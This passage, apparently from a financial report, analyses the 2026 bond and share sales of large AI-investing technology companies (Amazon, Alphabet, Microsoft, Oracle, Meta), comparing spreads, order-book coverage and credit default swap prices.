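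Amazon's interest costs depended far more on how much it borrowed than on the spread. Before the July sale, its long-term debt had almost doubled in six months, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. Quarterly interest expense rose from $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion in a year, though operating income was still about 21 times that expense.

The same holds for the hyperscalers as a group. If they sold $250 billion of bonds in 2026, as Goldman Sachs expected, an extra 20 basis points would cost them $500 million a year in interest. Even Bank of America's full 60 basis points would cost $1.5 billion a year, or 0.2% of the $750 billion Goldman expected them to spend on capital projects. The interest on their older fixed-rate bonds would not change.

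But Goldman expected their operations to generate only about $778 billion, which would leave little for dividends, share buybacks, investments in AI developers or the repayment of old debt. They could easily afford a higher interest rate, but it would have been hard to stop borrowing without cutting back somewhere.

### Will they borrow at any price?

Alphabet and Amazon raised their spending plans soon after Amazon's expensive sale. Alphabet increased its 2026 forecast by $15 billion in late July, to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026) reports. About a week later, Amazon raised its own from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)* (2026). Amazon's $20 billion increase is 400 times the extra $50 million of interest.

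This supports the fund managers at Wellington and Newfleet who thought the companies would keep selling bonds regardless of market conditions. BNY likewise calls the companies "price-insensitive borrowers". TwentyFour Asset Management's explanation is that the hyperscalers earned an average return of 17.75% on invested capital over 20 years, while they could borrow at 5.5% to 7%. Spreads had widened by about 30 basis points without deterring them from borrowing.

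That comparison makes the decision look easier than it is, because the 17.75% comes largely from search, software and online retail, and new data centres may earn much less. If a data centre returns 7%, a few tenths of a point on the interest rate matter. The companies' expected earnings from AI are therefore more important to their borrowing than the spread, at least while the spread moves by tenths of a point.

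Banks' exposure limits could restrain the borrowers sooner. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that banks cap their exposure to any one company and buy credit default swaps (CDS) to stay below the cap. For most hyperscalers, the cost of those swaps had risen even more than bond spreads, which makes it more expensive for banks to take on more of their business.

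### Selling shares instead of bonds

Some people in the market thought rising borrowing costs would eventually push Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to sell shares instead. Alphabet had already done so. On 1 June it announced an $80 billion share sale, made up of $30 billion through banks, $10 billion to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and $40 billion to be sold gradually on the stock market. Investors wanted more than the $30 billion offered through banks, so Alphabet increased that portion to about $35 billion (Alphabet, 2026).

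Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) gives a total of $90 billion, which is higher than the $85 billion this implies. BTW Media (2026) reports that Alphabet raised $49.6 billion from shares in the second quarter. That fits the higher total, since the gradual share sales were not due to start until the third quarter. Alphabet also raised $20.3 billion from bonds in the second quarter, after repayments. About $30 billion of the share money would cover taxes on employees' stock awards rather than AI, according to Pulse 2.0's *Alphabet Raises $80 Billion To Expand AI Infrastructure And Compute Capacity* (2026).

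Alphabet's share sale is weak evidence that higher borrowing costs drive companies to sell shares. It came five weeks before Amazon's July bond sale, when bond investors were still lending to Alphabet at low spreads. Alphabet said it wanted a balance of cash flow, debt and equity, and its debt had just passed $100 billion. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than bondholders, so another 20 basis points on a bond doesn't make selling shares cheaper than borrowing. A company is more likely to sell shares to protect its credit rating, as Oracle did in February, or because bond funds have no room for more of its debt.

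JPMorgan expected bonds to remain a much larger source of funding than new equity. In a June forecast cited by Donahue and colleagues, it projected that hyperscalers, data-centre owners and others would spend $5.5 trillion on AI capital projects over five years. Investment-grade bonds would supply about $2.1 trillion of this and new equity about $400 billion.

### Bond indices and other borrowers

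By mid-July the bonds were among the worst performers in every market where the companies had issued them, but index funds had to keep buying them. UBS estimated that the five hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade index, weighted by sensitivity to yields, could rise from 6% to 7–8% by the end of 2026. Slok thought their unweighted share could approach 10% by 2030.

The hyperscalers' bonds already affected the index slightly. They made up about 5% of it, so a widening of 20 basis points in their spreads would raise the average spread by 1 basis point. PIMCO found that the dollar index had done worse in 2026 with the hyperscalers than without them. There were also large differences between bonds that the average didn't show. Some bonds' spreads had widened by at least 30 basis points more than the index over two months. By early August, the share of the dollar market made up of such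 bonds had recently reached its highest level since the tariff shock of April 2025.

By July, other companies were not paying noticeably higher spreads. Spreads on BBB-rated industrial bonds had narrowed since November, and BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* describes investment-grade spreads as close to their narrowest since Covid. High Treasury yields kept demand strong.

UBS feared that this would change. It expected investors to make room for long-dated hyperscaler bonds by selling bonds from other technology and telecoms companies first, then from utilities and industrial manufacturers. Weaker AI borrowers were already having trouble. Prime Data Centers, for example, postponed a bond sale in July.

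*Big tech, big debt*, a European Central Bank blog post (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), found little harm to other borrowers in Europe. Coverage of hyperscalers' euro bonds had fallen slightly since mid-2026, while coverage for euro-area companies stayed strong. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as the hyperscalers, which may be one reason for their strong coverage. But the hyperscalers made up only slightly more than 1% of the euro corporate bond indices, about a quarter of their share in the US.

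## Did demand recover after July?

Thirty days after Amazon's July sale, Alphabet sold the same amount of dollar bonds and drew almost twice as many orders. Order books stayed large into November, but Alphabet, Meta and Oracle all had to pay higher spreads than earlier in the year.

### Alphabet's August sale

On Thursday 6 August Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds in ten tranches, maturing in two to 40 years. Demand peaked at about $115 billion, or 4.6 times the amount sold (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). Among AI borrowers, only Oracle in February and Amazon in March had drawn more demand that year. Investors had been gloomier a few weeks earlier, when Alphabet's higher spending plan helped set off a fall in technology bonds.

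The banks initially offered spreads up to 40 basis points above those on Alphabet's existing bonds, according to 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026). 新浪财经 (2026) reports that the forty-year tranche opened at 155 basis points over Treasuries and ended at 130. If that tranche started with the full 40-point premium, the 25-point cut left a new-issue concession of about 15 points. In February, Alphabet paid a spread of 95 basis points on its forty-year bond.

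Coverage had been a little higher in February, at just over 5x, but that sale was $5 billion smaller. The difference in size would explain most of the gap in coverage, based on Hotchkiss and colleagues' estimate of the effect of deal size. Alphabet had more or less regained its February coverage, but at a spread 35 basis points higher.

The $115 billion is the peak value of orders, so it doesn't show how much remained after the spread was cut. At the average withdrawal rate, a cut of 25 basis points would have left about $92 billion, for coverage of 3.7x. At the rate seen in Amazon's July sale, it would have left about $66 billion, for coverage of 2.6x. Even the lower ratio would be well above Amazon's final 1.6x.

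### Why did Alphabet draw more orders than Amazon?

| | Amazon, 7 July | Alphabet, 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Maturities | 3 to 40 years | 2 to 40 years |
| S&P rating | AA | AA+ |
| Opening spread, 40 years | 145 bp | 155 bp |
| Final spread, 40 years | 125 bp | 130 bp |
| Peak orders | $62 billion | $115 billion |
| Dollar bonds sold earlier in 2026 | $37 billion | $20 billion |

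The opening price explains only a small part of the gap. Ten extra basis points would normally add about 8% to a book, or $5 billion to Amazon's $62 billion, but Alphabet's book was $53 billion larger. The two sales also opened at about the same premium to each company's older bonds. Bank of America put Amazon's final concession on its longest bonds at around 20 basis points, and the banks had already cut the spread by 20, which implies an opening premium of about 40.

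Alphabet was a slightly safer borrower than Amazon, and it had just strengthened its finances by selling nearly $85 billion of shares. It also had not sold dollar bonds for six months, compared with four for Amazon. Amazon's sale surprised investors who had just bought $50 billion of bonds from Nvidia and SpaceX.

Alphabet also told investors, through the banks running the sale, that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. 第一财经 wrote that this was probably meant to calm fears of a flood of technology debt. If the plan already applied to 2026, the August sale was Alphabet's last in the US that year.

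Like Oracle's plan in February, the schedule reduced the risk that new supply would soon push down the price of the bonds investors had just bought. Funds also had less reason to save cash for the next Alphabet sale.

The promise was fairly loose, though. Alphabet could keep it and still sell much more each time, and it applied only to the US. Later in August the company raised A$5.5 billion ($3.9 billion) in its first Australian-dollar sale, according to 24.ae (2026), and in November it turned to Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. It is also unclear how many orders the schedule brought in. Amazon had also said in July that it planned no more dollar bonds that year, but investors still withdrew a third of their orders.

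The orders for Alphabet's bonds in August suggest that July was not a lasting loss of demand for AI debt. Funds could hardly have ordered $115 billion of them if most had reached their limit on debt from the whole group of companies a month earlier. Limits on single companies fit both sales better, because investors had already bought far more dollar bonds from Amazon than from Alphabet in 2026. Funds may also have held money back in July for a better price, since spreads had risen by August. But Alphabet is one of the strongest borrowers, and its one sale doesn't show that Amazon could have drawn as many orders.

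### Amazon's first sterling bonds

Amazon's next large sale was in September, when it sold £4.25 billion of sterling bonds, slightly more than expected, in four tranches maturing in three to 19 years. The final order book was £10.65 billion, or 2.5 times the amount sold, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN)’s Debut Sterling Bond Sale Prices Bigger, But Demand Cools* (2026). The article compares this unfavourably with Alphabet's February sale.

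Alphabet's sterling bonds had been 5.5x covered, but that figure includes the unusually popular 100-year bond. Without it, Alphabet had about £20.5 billion of orders for £4.5 billion of bonds, or 4.6x. The £30 billion order total was also probably a peak, and losing a typical fifth of the £20.5 billion would reduce coverage to about 3.6x. Amazon's coverage was still lower than Alphabet's, but perhaps by 1x rather than 3x.

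The sterling deal's coverage of 2.5x was higher than the 1.6x at the end of Amazon's July dollar sale. However, the sterling deal was less than a quarter of the size, and sterling funds did not already own any Amazon bonds in sterling.

### Three dollar sales in six days

After Alphabet's August sale, the hyperscalers stayed out of the dollar bond market for twelve weeks, until Microsoft sold bonds on 29 October. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the five companies sold $182 billion of US bonds in 2026 up to the end of October. Their seven big sales, including these two, add up to exactly that amount, so there was no other large sale between Alphabet's and Microsoft's. Vanguard's data in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* put the total at $132 billion up to 31 July, or 11% of US investment-grade supply, compared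 with 6% in 2025.

Microsoft, Oracle and Meta then raised $50 billion between 29 October and 3 November. The timing was poor because Meta had just reported its first cash burn in more than a decade, Alphabet had burned $9.07 billion in a quarter, and investors had sold shares in both. Unlike its rivals, Microsoft still expected positive free cash flow in the year to June 2027, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026).

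Microsoft sold $25 billion in ten tranches, its first US investment-grade bonds since 2017. Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only listed US companies with the top AAA rating from both Moody's and S&P (金融界, *微软(MSFT.US)时隔9年重返美国投资级债市 拟筹250亿美元加码AI投资*, 2026). The sale was more than four times oversubscribed (Söderlund, *Storslam för Microsoft*, 2026), so orders probably peaked at over $100 billion.

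The ten-year bond ended at a spread of 65 basis points and the thirty-year at 95. Both spreads were 15 basis points below what Amazon had paid in July for the same maturities. But Alphabet, with a lower rating, had paid only 63 basis points on its ten-year bond in February.

Microsoft also seems to have paid a substantial concession. Atkins reports that Microsoft's older bonds due in 2057 traded at a spread of 74 basis points that week, so the new bonds due in 2056 paid 21 basis points more. The comparison is rough because the old bonds have a much lower interest rate and trade well below face value. The new five-, ten- and thirty-year bonds weakened by another 2 to 3 basis points in early trading the next day, after disappointing results from Amazon and Intel.

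### Oracle returns early

Oracle said in February that it didn't expect to sell any more bonds in 2026, but on 2 November it sold $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of new shares. The $20 billion total equalled the four-year limit on outside funding that the company had set five days earlier, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文拟股债齐发募资200亿美元 五天前刚设的四年融资上限或一次用满* (2026).

The banks opened the new twenty-year bond at a spread of about 360 basis points, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026). In February, Oracle's twenty-year bond had opened at 200 and ended at 170. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reports that the new fixed-rate bonds pay between 7% and 8.65%. If the highest rate belongs to the twenty-year bond, its final spread was roughly 335 basis points, judging by the Treasury yields implied by Microsoft's sale. Oracle also sold new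 shares at $116, 11.2% below the last close before the announcement.

Part of the higher cost came from S&P's July downgrade. Oracle's return also showed investors who had relied on its February statement that a borrower can change its plans within nine months. Alphabet's twice-a-year schedule is no more binding than Oracle's statement was.

### Meta pays more for the same coverage

On Tuesday 3 November Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds in five tranches. Orders peaked at $58 billion, 3.9 times the amount sold, which was about average for the peak on large technology sales in 2026, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026).

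Demand for Meta's bonds seems to have been weaker in November than in April. The company sold 40% fewer bonds and orders also fell by 40%, so the ratio was close to April's peak ratio of about 3.8x or 3.9x, depending on rounding. Hotchkiss and colleagues' estimate implies that a sale this much smaller should have had coverage of about 5.2x.

Meta also had to offer a far higher spread. Its longest bond, due in 2056, was first offered at about 250 basis points and ended at 220. According to 金融界, the final spread was nearly 90 basis points higher than on Meta's April bonds. Meta paid 40 basis points more on this thirty-year bond than Oracle, which has a much lower credit rating, paid on its own in February.

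Moody's rated Meta's new bonds Aa3, its fourth-highest grade, and expected the company to keep more cash than debt, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). Meta had $83.67 billion of debt at the end of September and had just expanded its plans to sell shares, which could raise up to $97.5 billion. Selling that many shares should protect bondholders, but it also indicates how much money Meta expected to need.

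The next day Meta opened its first euro bond sale, with maturities of four to 38 years, as Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026) reports. The sale raised €9 billion and drew €53 billion of orders, a record for a corporate bond sale in Europe, according to 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026). Coverage was 5.9x. Alphabet had sold the same amount in euros in May, with about €25 billion of orders during the sale.

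Meta had planned to raise $20 billion across both currencies, which left about $5 billion for the euro bonds, but it sold about twice that amount in euros. European funds had never been able to buy Meta's bonds in euros before, so many had room for them in their portfolios, and the bonds offered a high yield. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, attributes the extra cost to deeper worries about funding AI.

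Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout* counts $48 billion of hyperscaler bonds in European currencies in 2026, more than triple the total for 2025. The sales before Meta's add up to about that much, so adding Meta's would bring the total to roughly $58 billion.

### Did the ratio recover?

| Dollar bond sale | Amount sold | Peak orders | Peak coverage | Final spread on a long bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
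| Amazon, 7 July | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5x | 110 bp (30 years) |
| Alphabet, 6 August | $25 billion | $115 billion | 4.6x | 130 bp (40 years) |
| Microsoft, 29 October | $25 billion | over $100 billion | over 4x | 95 bp (30 years) |
| Oracle, 2 November | $10 billion | – | – | about 335 bp (20 years, estimated) |
| Meta, 3 November | $15 billion | $58 billion | 3.9x | 220 bp (30 years) |

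Peak coverage rose from 2.5x in July to between 3.9x and 4.6x in August and the autumn. Extending Slok's monthly series with the totals above would overstate the recovery, taking coverage from under 2x in July to about 4.6x in August and around 4x in the autumn. The July figure in that series is close to Amazon's final ratio, while the later figures are peaks or probable peaks.

Investors were willing to place large orders again, but the spreads show that they distinguished much more sharply between borrowers. Microsoft and Meta sold thirty-year bonds five days apart, and Meta's paid 125 basis points more. Supply alone can't explain this gap, because Microsoft was selling $10 billion more than Meta that week. Microsoft had the advantage of not having sold bonds for nine years, but it was also still producing spare cash, and Meta wasn't. UBS had predicted in July that buyers would become more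 selective about the companies' finances, and the autumn sales support that prediction better than the July sale did.

More bond supply was also coming. The cloud companies that Bloomberg Intelligence follows expected to invest nearly $4.5 trillion over three years, according to 金融界.

### Why did default insurance get more expensive?

The price of credit default swaps (CDS) rose even as the order books refilled. On 6 September Slok compared the hyperscalers' CDS with those of banks. 鲍 reports in *Apollo警告：云计算巨头信用风险悄然攀升，与银行的CDS利差从零走阔至60基点* that the gap had widened from almost nothing in October 2025 to about 60 basis points. The banks' CDS had stayed near 40 basis points, so the hyperscalers' must have risen from about 40 to about 100.

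At the end of October, insuring Meta's debt cost 116 basis points a year and insuring Oracle's cost about 275, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At that rate, insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds would have cost about $275,000 a year. The rate for Oracle had been 189 basis points in mid-July.

Traders often turn a CDS price into a rough chance of default by assuming that lenders would lose 60% of their money:

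**Yearly chance of default ≈ CDS price ÷ share of the debt lost in a default**

For Oracle this gives a chance of default of 2.75% ÷ 60%, or about 4.6% a year, and for Meta about 1.9%. Both are probably too high, because sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk and can charge more when many people need cover, even if default is no more likely.

Slok thought the rise did reflect the companies' credit risk. Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story* rejects the idea that the rise came from banks hedging the new bonds they were selling. Slok argues that banks are the largest issuers of investment-grade bonds, so hedging of new bonds should have pushed up the banks' CDS too. 鲍 supports his concern about credit with FactSet figures that put Amazon's forward free cash flow at minus $30 billion and Microsoft's at $33.4 billion.

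The argument about banks isn't conclusive. Banks have borrowed heavily for decades, so hedging their debt is routine. The hyperscalers' debt grew very quickly, and lenders that had reached their limit for Meta or Oracle would need protection on those companies, as MSCI had described. That could raise the price of hyperscalers' CDS without raising the banks'. But hedging can't easily explain why Oracle's insurance cost more than twice Meta's, so at least part of the price must reflect doubts about repayment.

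CDS prices can rise while order books are full because an order book counts only buyers. An investor who thinks Meta's bonds are too risky places no order, which doesn't reduce the orders from other investors. That investor can also buy CDS, which pushes up their price. Meta's shareholders, suppliers and bank lenders can buy them too, even if they never wanted its bonds.

A fund may also think Meta is more likely to default than it was in April and still prefer its new bonds at 220 basis points to the old ones at 130. Meta's new five-year notes paid 5.85%, about 110 basis points more than the Treasury yield implied by Microsoft's sale a few days earlier. Insuring them against default cost 116 basis points, which would have used up all the extra income, so most buyers presumably kept the risk.

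Oracle's bonds kept falling after its November sale. On 4 December the yield on its dollar bond due in 2031 reached a record 8.47%, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文2031年到期美元债收益率升至8.47% 创历史新高* (2026). If Treasury yields had not moved much since late October, the spread was about 370 basis points. Oracle had sold five-year bonds in February at a spread of 115 basis points.
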